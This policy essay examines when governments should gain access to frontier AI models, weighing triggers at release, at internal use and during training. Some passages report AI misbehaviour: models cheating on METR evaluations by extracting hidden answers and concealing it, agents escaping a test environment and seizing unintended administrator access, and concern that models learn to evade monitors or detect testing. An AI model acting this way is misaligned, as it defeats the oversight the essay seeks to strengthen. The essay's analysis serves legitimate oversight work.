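Most of the documented testing periods are much shorter than 30 days. The blogger miclchen collected them from developers' system cards and METR's reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so the table includes only entries with a quotation from the original document. Many companies never disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical.

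| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the safeguards |
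| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted as long as the 20 business days in the European code of practice. For Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed significant time to develop the experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

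These periods are short partly because companies set them. The 30 days in Gottheimer's bill would be about four times as long as CAISI had for either Opus model, and a company could not shorten that period to fit a launch date. So the record is stronger evidence against voluntary testing than against starting at release.

More days of testing would not solve every problem. METR could not reliably estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle, because the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR had the final model and did not consider any of these estimates robust.

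The version that testers examine may also differ from the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had final weights but unfinished safeguards, which OpenAI kept attacking with outside partners during a limited preview and strengthened before general release. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards for many different requests. A test report written at the start of the preview therefore understates the protection the public later got, which is safer than overstating it.

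Outsiders can see when a model is released but often can't tell whether anyone tested it. Under the White House's voluntary framework, neither the government nor the companies must publish results or even say that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Unless a law required companies or officials to confirm each review, the public would lose much of the benefit of a visible trigger.

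### What counts as a release?

A preview for chosen partners is the hardest borderline case. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. A rule triggered by public release would miss such a model, but the June executive order appears to apply earlier. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) quotes the order as asking for access before developers "release such models to other trusted partners", which supports MeriTalk's reading over ML Strategies'.

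But a hold before a preview can do harm. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. A 30-day wait would have left some of them unfixed for longer. OpenAI used its preview of GPT-5.6 for further testing and, at the government's request, started with a small group of trusted partners whose names it shared with officials. Lawmakers could follow the same sequence by giving officials access when the first partner gets it and applying any hold only to wider release.

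A single customer can misuse a model only so much itself, but it may give many other people access. Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in Bing five weeks before OpenAI released the model. A rule that ignored sales to single customers would have missed this use, even though the search engine was open to the public. A rule that counted every outsider, on the other hand, would treat hiring a contractor to test the model as a release, and a company might put off outside testing to postpone government access. It would make more sense to count only outsiders who use the model for their own purposes. A company could still describe its first customers as testers, so officials would have to look at what those customers did with the model.

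Supplying a version made only for a government is also a release, because the agency is outside the developer, but the date may be secret and the buyer may want fewer safeguards than the public version has. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An inspector who answers to the buyer has little reason to object to weaker safeguards. Gottheimer's bill gives the reviews to the NSA, an intelligence agency that might want such a model itself. A civilian body such as CAISI would be more independent, but it would need clearance to see a classified version.

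Release matters most when a company publishes a model's weights. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but nobody can take back weights that people have copied, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Tests before publication should therefore concentrate on the model without safeguards, and the power to delay release matters more here than in any other case. Once the weights are public, testers no longer need the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement. Testers can then warn defenders, but too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

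Routine disputes would arise most often over updates to released models. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that it continually changes its models, and that scores for older ones may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Such small changes hardly justify a new review each time. But a model can also become more capable without new training. OpenAI's card shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model uses on a problem, so a company could offer customers a stronger product by raising it.

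MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations for Gottheimer's bill. The most important part of them might be the definition of a "substantial" modification, which would trigger a second review. Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a change is substantial. Mythos 5.1 sounds like a minor update, yet ITPro treated AISI's exclusion from its testing as a serious setback, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. A better criterion would be a gain on tests of dangerous abilities, though the company would have to run those tests itself before anyone knew whether the model needed another government review.

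### What a company has already committed

By the time a model is nearly finished, the company has often promised it to customers and planned its revenue around the launch. Testers then work under pressure to confirm a decision the company has already made. Apollo's withdrawal from the Opus 4.6 assessment fits this worry, since the model launched within two weeks of Apollo receiving its first checkpoint. But companies sometimes change their plans late. OpenAI replaced a broad launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview because officials asked, and it delayed Astra by some weeks. Advocates of a release trigger can also reply that companies will plan for a fixed review period if they know its length in advance.

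How much a late finding matters depends on what testers find. A company can repair a weak filter within weeks, as OpenAI did during the GPT-5.6 preview. A bad tendency in the model itself may require more training, and by then the company has few easy options. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began the preview, METR reported that it had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same software, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Twelve days later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped from OpenAI's test environment. METR had not called for OpenAI to stop, because it judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement. Still, METR had found the relevant tendency, and the finding made little difference at that stage.

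Acting after release is more disruptive. When Washington forced Anthropic's strongest models offline in June, customers lost a product they were already using. Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI did its testing only days earlier and that the results had little influence on the decision, so earlier testing alone might not have helped.

The most damaging objection to starting at release is that a developer can keep its best model inside and release a weaker one. A release trigger slightly encourages this, because only release brings the burden of a review. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI's two July disclosures of misbehaving models both involved models the public never had. Companies need revenue, so most strong models will probably reach customers eventually, but the government would get access to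 them only then.

Testers can partly make up for this by estimating what comes next. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR focused on whether further development could let AI systems automate research or copy themselves to other computers, and it extrapolated from the trend in capabilities to judge this. After testing GPT-5, it had concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to bring those dangers without a dramatic break in the trend. The method works while progress is steady, but it would fail for a model like Mythos Preview, whose gains exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend.

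In a release review, testers can also ask about models the company hasn't released. During the GPT-5.6 evaluation, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents. METR found it reassuring that the company had caught and reported them, because worse behaviour would then probably be discovered too. But if later models seem to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says testers in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine whether they have, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

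## How would access triggered by internal use work?

A law could start giving testers that deeper access when the company's own staff or AI systems begin using a model for real work. That moment can be hard to identify. A release has a date, but internal use usually begins with a few researchers trying a new model on their own problems, then grows as other teams ask for it, engineers connect it to more tools and people come to depend on it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can go from an experiment to something the company relies on without any single moment that clearly counts as deployment.

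Internal use is often also research. When engineers have a new model write code for its successor, they get work done and also learn what the model can do. A company could honestly call this either testing or use. Kwon and Casper warn that a law covering too much of this activity may discourage useful experiments, while one covering too little lets companies escape it by relabelling what they do.

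The California and New York laws both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. It could mean how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many systems they have connected it to or how far they rely on its output. The ambiguity matters little while the company only has to review its own risk assessments, but if the same word gave officials a right to examine the model, companies would have good reason to dispute its meaning. California could still ask for more precision, since *Trust but Verify*, the study of how to implement its law, lists the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the choices the state faces.

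### Five possible definitions

Kwon and Casper distinguish functional thresholds from mechanical ones. A functional threshold depends on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure. A mechanical threshold depends on a quantity, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. Functional thresholds are more closely tied to the danger, but regulators would have to trust the company for much of the information they need. Regulators can check a quantity more easily, but a mechanical threshold may cover harmless use and miss dangerous use.

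Under the simplest definition, access would begin when anyone in the company outside the team that built the model first uses it. An inspector could find the date in the records of who has permission to log in. But the company decides who belongs to the team, and could add 500 engineers to it on paper. A colleague trying a poor prototype for an afternoon before the company deletes it would also trigger access. And the definition would miss any danger that arises among the builders. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and they may all have belonged to the team that made it. Counting people instead of teams, for example by starting access when the hundredth employee gets permission to use the model, would help with the first two problems.

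Use in AI research is closer to what worries most advocates of early access. In their paper on disclosure about internal models, Charnock and colleagues list what they call privileged tasks, which a rule could adopt: AI research, machine-learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the company's core systems. They include models that customers can also use. A misaligned model could tamper with safety research or poison its successor's training data whether or not outsiders have access to it.

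Almost every model at a frontier company, including old and weak ones, does some of these tasks, so lawmakers would have to combine this definition with a compute threshold. Officials would also struggle to measure how much research a model does. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Khan noted in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. An inspector could more easily establish whether a model has done any such work at all, using code records and interviews. A company could still delay the trigger by calling the first weeks of use a trial. The definition also misses sensitive work outside AI research, such as analysing detailed data about users to make a service more engaging. And a model being tested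 is not itself doing research, so the July test at OpenAI would not clearly have counted.

Lawmakers could instead start access once a company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model, or once a certain number of agents were working at the same time. Computing power is the better measure because a company can define an agent however it likes. The company's logs record how much computing power it uses, and if it rents its chips, the cloud provider may have records too. Kwon and Casper add that a limit on cumulative computing would cap the model's exposure to theft or misuse before the company has met its obligations.

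If mandatory access began once internal use passed a set volume, a company could stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several variants of a model and counting each separately. The threshold would also cover a model that only sorts millions of emails, but miss a small number of agents with dangerous permissions. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges that led to the Hugging Face attack, a twenty-fifth of the number Anthropic was running on its main internal platform in August. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research might not have covered those 1,200 agents.

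Access could also begin when the developer's own tests find a dangerous capability. Kwon and Casper give sophisticated deception, operation beyond set limits and advanced skill in biology or chemistry as examples. This trigger follows the danger most directly and exempts weak models, however many people use them. But the company runs the tests, so it can delay them or do them badly, and it might train the model to pass. Officials couldn't rerun the tests to check, because they would get access only after the company's tests had found a danger. The measurements may be unclear even if the company is honest. METR's estimates of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol could handle differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating, so if the law had set the threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had crossed it.

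The remaining option is to start government access when the company lets the model change its main code, start training runs, read customer data or reach the stored weights, or when staff use a version with reduced safeguards. Permission settings leave records that an inspector can compare with the company's account. A company could get around the rule by giving these permissions to an older model that officials have already examined and having the new model send requests to the older one.

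The "reduced safeguards" half of this definition would bring in nearly every model at once, including those that safety researchers use for harmless experiments, because companies routinely keep helpful-only versions for research. The "sensitive systems" half is narrower, but a list of granted permissions would miss access that a model gains without permission. OpenAI's agents, for example, took administrator control of an internal software store that the company had never meant to give them. The rule would therefore have to cover what a model could plausibly reach, including during tests in which it can run code.

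### A model's first 24 weeks

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Fifty researchers start using a new model in week 1. Forty of them built it, and the other ten are working on its successor. All 50 use a version with its refusals removed, on separate computers, to write and correct code for experiments. At the start of week 6, the company gives 5,000 agents access to its main code and lets them start training runs. The number of agents grows at a constant rate to 30,000 by the start of week 12. In week 10, the company runs its full set of safety tests and finds that the model is highly skilled at cyberattacks. It releases the model at the start of week 24.

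| Definition | When it fires | Time before release | How the company could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use outside the building team | Week 1 | 23 weeks | Count all 50 researchers as one team: week 6, 18 weeks |
| Use in AI research | Week 1 | 23 weeks | Call the first weeks a trial: week 6, 18 weeks |
| Use with reduced safeguards | Week 1 | 23 weeks | Leave the refusals on: no trigger |
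| Access to sensitive systems | Week 6 | 18 weeks | Have staff enter the agents' code by hand, which is impractical with 5,000 agents |
| 10,000 agents at once | Week 7 | Almost 17 weeks | Split the agents among four variants and count each separately: no trigger |
| Dangerous capability in the company's tests | Week 10 | 14 weeks | Postpone the tests to week 20: 4 weeks |
| Release | Week 24 | None | Keep the model inside the company |

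If the law already gave officials the model 30 days before release, each gain would be 30 days smaller. Testers would still gain far more time than they usually get now, since most of the documented testing periods lasted a week or two. Of the triggers, the amount of use is the most sensitive to the threshold lawmakers choose. If they set it at 40,000 agents instead of 10,000, use would never reach the threshold in this case.

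For harm that starts inside the company, the timing of access should be judged by how much internal use occurs before testers finish, not by how many weeks remain before release. Suppose an examination takes 20 business days, or four weeks. If it begins in week 1, testers finish at the start of week 5, a week before the first 5,000 agents arrive. If it begins in week 6, when the model first reaches sensitive systems, about 22,000 agents are at work by the time testers finish. If it begins in week 10, all 30,000 have been working for two weeks by then. So only the definitions that are met in week 1 give officials results before large-scale internal use, and all of those depend on labels or settings that the company controls. Access to sensitive systems is much harder to disguise, but for testers to finish in time, the company would have to give them the model some weeks before granting that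 access, or delay granting it until they finish.

A week 1 examination would also be a less accurate guide to the released model, which may change considerably over the next 23 weeks, so testers would have to look again before release. But testers who arrive during internal use can study things that a release test doesn't include. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They add that in May 2026 METR published the first assessment of internal-use risks to span several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it examine the strongest models they were using in-house. Companies can therefore arrange such access, at least for a tester they have chosen.

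### The companies' own rules

Some developers already set conditions on internal use, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, provides for risk reports that cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any internal agent system that is a substantial advance on the most capable systems so far. According to OpenAI's *AI policy window*, Astra models had to pass alignment tests before broader internal use, and the company began monitoring everything they did, including their written reasoning.

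A law could tie government access to these checks, so that the state gets the model when the company starts its own tests before wide internal use. Lawmakers would not need to invent a new threshold, and the company could hardly claim that nothing important was happening. But words such as "widely" and "broader" are as vague as "extensively", and the company can change its policy. If the check triggered government access, the company would have a reason to run it later or to treat more of the early use as a trial. The checks can also miss problems, as OpenAI's did with the unwanted behaviour of its long-horizon model.

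*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, addresses part of this problem. Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. Officials could raise those standards but never lower them below a level already set. The framework would state how the company tests for each type of risk, which results oblige it to act and when it notifies the government. "Deployment" would include internal use, so the same duties would apply whoever was using the model. Federal examiners would test models against the standards and against the thresholds in the company's own framework.

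The blueprint would apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would limit companies' freedom to choose convenient thresholds, but officials would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What companies would have to disclose

Under the blueprint, companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their AI research and how people supervise it, and would report any material change within four business days. In October the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working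 out the government's relationship with developers.

Disclosure could give officials the facts they need to tell whether the conditions for access have been met, though it would not itself give them access. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four areas. On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and what share of its internal computing runs on them. On use, it would list the tasks the models do and how long they work without human direction. It would also describe its safeguards and how it has tested them, and its internal rules, including who has access and what staff may not do with the models.

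Because companies may find the full list burdensome, Charnock and colleagues prioritised four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had run. That may be sensible for a general report, but officials enforcing a trigger based on the amount of use would need figures like these.

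Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Companies would send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators and publish only summaries, partly because publishing a jump in computing for internal research could push competitors to speed up their own research. They concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine its models, though they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a false report stays on record. That record may embarrass the company after an incident, but officials would want to know about the risks before one.

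### Chilled experiments, endless variants and constant change

Companies' most obvious complaint is that researchers would experiment less. If the definition triggers access in week 1, the 50 researchers in the example would start a government examination by trying out a model that the company might abandon in week 3. A team that expects inspectors may choose a conventional variation over an unusual one, and the missed experiments would be hard to notice. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns against taking any decision to slow AI lightly, since advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures.

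The complaint is strongest against a trigger that comes with a hold. Access alone does not stop anyone from working, although staff would have to prepare the model for testers and answer their questions. Lawmakers could also exempt small trials on computers cut off from the company's main systems. This would exempt the 50 researchers but not the 5,000 agents. Kwon and Casper argue that oversight of internal use need not add new constraints, because it would mainly extend precautions companies already take for comparable products they sell. Their argument is less convincing for an early research model with no comparable product. But some delay before wide internal use is evidently tolerable, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both imposed it on themselves.

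Another objection is that a company required to submit every variant of a model might have to submit dozens. Staff can adapt one model for many purposes, and Kwon and Casper describe how each copy may then develop in its own direction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, since a system's abilities depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. Under that approach, once one variant met the definition, officials could gain access to the whole family and choose which models to examine. Their choice would matter, since testers who had examined only GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face attack could have missed the more dangerous research model.

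The hardest objection to answer is that internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be substantially different, although the company could call each change immaterial. Their suggestions include triggers based on new capabilities or new high-stakes uses, and logs of every modification for officials to audit. A simple addition would be to measure change from the last version officials examined. A company could then not avoid a trigger by dividing a large change into many small ones, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as large.

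Charnock and colleagues would avoid a full report after every change. They cite a proposal that a company update its report when something invalidates its earlier argument that the model is safe, and make the new report as detailed as the increase in risk requires. If little has changed, the company could mostly confirm what it said before, but it would always report new uses on privileged tasks. They admit that frequent changes might still lead companies to rush their reports.

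Reports at fixed intervals would not be enough. If the company in the example reported in week 1 and again 90 days later, the first report would describe 50 researchers and the second, late in week 13, would describe 30,000 agents that had already been working for almost two weeks. If the company also had to report material changes within four business days, officials would learn about the first 5,000 agents in week 6, provided the company accepted that giving them access to its main code was a material change.

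## How would notice and access during training work?

A duty to report material changes covers only companies and models that officials already know about, and a model still in training may be unknown outside the company. A government that wants to act during training therefore needs two separate duties, one requiring companies to give notice and one requiring them to give access. Notice can begin as soon as a company plans a training run, before there is any model to examine. The value of access depends on how much officials can learn from a half-trained model.

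Kwon and Casper describe the problem of notice as circular. A regulator normally works out whether the law covers an activity, demands information about it, checks whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules. When a model stays inside the company, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. It needs to know the model's training compute, abilities and uses to tell whether the law applies, but it can demand those facts only from a company the law covers. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could run a very capable system internally for years in breach of its duty to take part in testing, and the Energy Department would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released something.

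### Learning that a model exists

New York's registration duty will help officials identify large frontier developers. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer will have to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. California has no register, so its officials must work out for themselves which companies SB 53 covers. That is not very hard while there are only a handful of frontier developers, but finding out what they are building is much harder. Even if OpenAI had been on such a register in spring 2026, officials would still have known nothing about the research model that later broke into Hugging Face. Two years is also a long time between filings, given that Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in ten months.

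The state can learn about individual models through a compute threshold. The developer must notify the state when a training run passes a set number of operations, or when it knows the run will, as the EU already requires at 10^25. But the state depends on the company's own count. A company might also make a far more dangerous model by adding reinforcement learning to a base model it has already reported, and that work may never reach the threshold if the law counts only the new run.

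Cloud providers could be a second source of information. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 newer chips, and would probably have occupied half of OpenAI's stock for three months. A provider that rents out that many chips will notice, but it may know only how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The customer might be training one enormous model, running thousands of experiments or answering users' questions, so officials would mostly learn from a provider's report whom to ask. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider, so they would have to report their use themselves.

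Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reports that Anthropic thinks finding hidden training runs would be harder than verifying nuclear arms treaties, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. That comparison concerns rival countries that might cheat on a pause. A government looking for large runs on its own territory has an easier job, because it only has to check a few companies, which use data centers with only a few owners.

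Employees could reveal what a company fails to disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who books the chips for an undeclared run might not be covered. New York's law has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper warn that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand that regulators would care about it and accept a risk to their career. They still consider whistleblowers essential, because nobody else may be able to report a violation.

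The state would probably catch few hidden runs even with all these sources, so the penalty for hiding one has to be heavy. Kwon and Casper's options include fines scaled to revenue, a bar on releases until the company shows that it has complied internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their systems. Notice also carries a small security risk. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection from theft, and a government list of unreleased models would help spies find targets. A filing that gives only the planned compute, start date and site would reveal less than one that describes what the company expects the model to do.

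### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a duty of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the federal government about current or planned training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report how they protected the weights from theft and the results of their own safety tests.

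The order also required companies to report any very large computing cluster and its location. The interim threshold was a set of machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Officials would therefore have known where a company could train a covered model quickly and which runs companies had declared, and could have asked about any cluster with no declared run. A company could have avoided the cluster rule by dividing a run among several sites, but it would have had to move a great deal of data between them.

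In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have declared any covered training or cluster under way or planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Any run planned at least three months in advance would therefore have appeared in a filing before it began. In January 2024 the department had also proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

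The quarterly rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, saying that Biden's policies held back innovation. The reporting duty did not last long enough to show whether it could catch a company that failed to report. It gave officials documents but no right to query a model. No federal reporting duty for training has replaced it.

### Where the checkpoints could fall

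If officials are to have access as well as notice, the law must specify when during training they get it. The simplest rule sets one checkpoint at a fixed amount of compute. A stricter one repeats the access each time compute doubles or quadruples. Companies have used such intervals for their own tests. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at a fourfold increase. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that leading companies' policies typically require evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

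"Effective" compute adjusts the number of training operations to account for better methods. If a company finds a way to train twice as efficiently, effective compute doubles for the same number of operations. This measure tracks a model's ability more closely than the raw count, but officials would have to accept the company's own estimate of how much its methods had improved.

If the duty starts at 10^25 operations and a run ends at 10^27, checkpoints at every doubling of compute would fall seven times, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times 10^25. Checkpoints at every quadrupling would fall four times, at 1, 4, 16 and 64 times 10^25. If the duty started at 10^26, the figure in most of the American bills, the counts would drop to four and two.

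The next table assumes that pre-training takes 100 days at a constant speed.

| Design | Days on which access begins | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute, 10^26 | Day 10 | 1 |
| 10^25, then each doubling | Days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 | 7 |
| 10^25, then each quadrupling | Days 1, 4, 16 and 64 | 4 |
| Start of post-training | After day 100 | 1 |
| Each major reinforcement-learning run | Before each run | Depends on the company's plans |

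Doubling spaces the checkpoints badly within a single run. Five of the seven come in the first 16 days. If testers needed 20 business days for each, they would still be testing the first when the fifth arrived. No new checkpoint would reach them in the last 36 days. Doubling makes more sense across a series of models, where the steps may be months apart. Within one run, lawmakers would do better with a checkpoint every few weeks and another at the end.

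Closer checkpoints are, however, less likely to miss a sudden change in what a model can do. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework*, an essay that compares OpenAI's early policy with Anthropic's, cites research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. That ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and the essay argues that another risky change could take a threefold increase or less. A change that takes a threefold increase could begin and end between two checkpoints if they came at every quadrupling of compute, but not if they came at every doubling.

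The start of post-training is easier to identify than any point on a compute scale, because the company has stopped pre-training and has a complete base model. Some companies may repeat the two phases or run them together, so a law would need to define the point by what the developer does to the model, such as the first large run of reinforcement learning. Developers already stop to check at such runs. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and evaluated how they behaved. Companies can also pause earlier, as Anthropic did when it delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

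### What a half-trained model can show

A raw checkpoint does not reliably follow instructions, so testers have to draw out its abilities. Under OpenAI's first framework, staff would have done this by training each checkpoint further on dangerous tasks, then testing it with and without safeguards. Government testers could do the same if the law let them fine-tune the model, but they would have days or weeks for work that the company's post-training teams may do over months. If a half-trained model can already help with a dangerous task, the finished one probably can too, but testers learn much less from a failure.

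GPT-4 shows how long an ability can stay hidden. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this led the company to develop its later reasoning models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Testers in 2022 did not have the methods that drew much more out of a similar base model two years later.

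Testers can measure a model's perplexity at any checkpoint without getting the model to follow instructions. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen in training, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results.

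If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the mathematics model 47%. GPT-3.5 was a fluent chatbot, and nobody could have predicted from a ten-point increase that the mathematics model would solve open problems. Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those scores. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

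Other research gives more reason for hope about forecasting. METR cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who used results from about a hundred public models, without training new ones. They found that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth curve, and that scores on simple tests could predict how well models would do on more complex tasks. The two findings are compatible because forecasters can extend a curve for an ability they already measure, but have no curve for one that nobody has thought to test. Governments could still schedule their cyber and biology tests for the point at which a known curve approaches a dangerous level.

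Comparing checkpoints could also reveal dishonesty that a test of the finished model would miss. OpenAI's research models cheated more as their training went on, and METR worries that later models may learn to hide it. If an early checkpoint cheats openly and a later one seems honest, testers with both versions can look at whether the training in between stopped the cheating or rewarded cheating that monitors could not see. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it already tests during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, which is a reason to collect evidence from earlier versions.

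### Gains that compute does not count

A compute trigger works best when more computing power makes better models, and that link weakened for several years. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations. Transformer, citing Epoch AI, reports that it used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability, including reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer. In *Updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

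Pachocki's figures show the same thing. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The figures are uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time and admits it has little unseen text to measure on. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced part of the graph's shape. But if thezvi is right, testers who had access only at pre-training checkpoints would have seen much the same model each time while the products became far more capable.

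Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the FRONTIER Act would, closes part of the gap. It does not capture gains from letting a model think longer or connecting it to better tools. It also counts an efficient training run as small, even if the resulting model is highly capable.

Lawmakers could instead tie access to perplexity, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He did not propose perplexity as a trigger for government access. Such a trigger would have the opposite weakness from a test of the finished product, because it would miss the gains from reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

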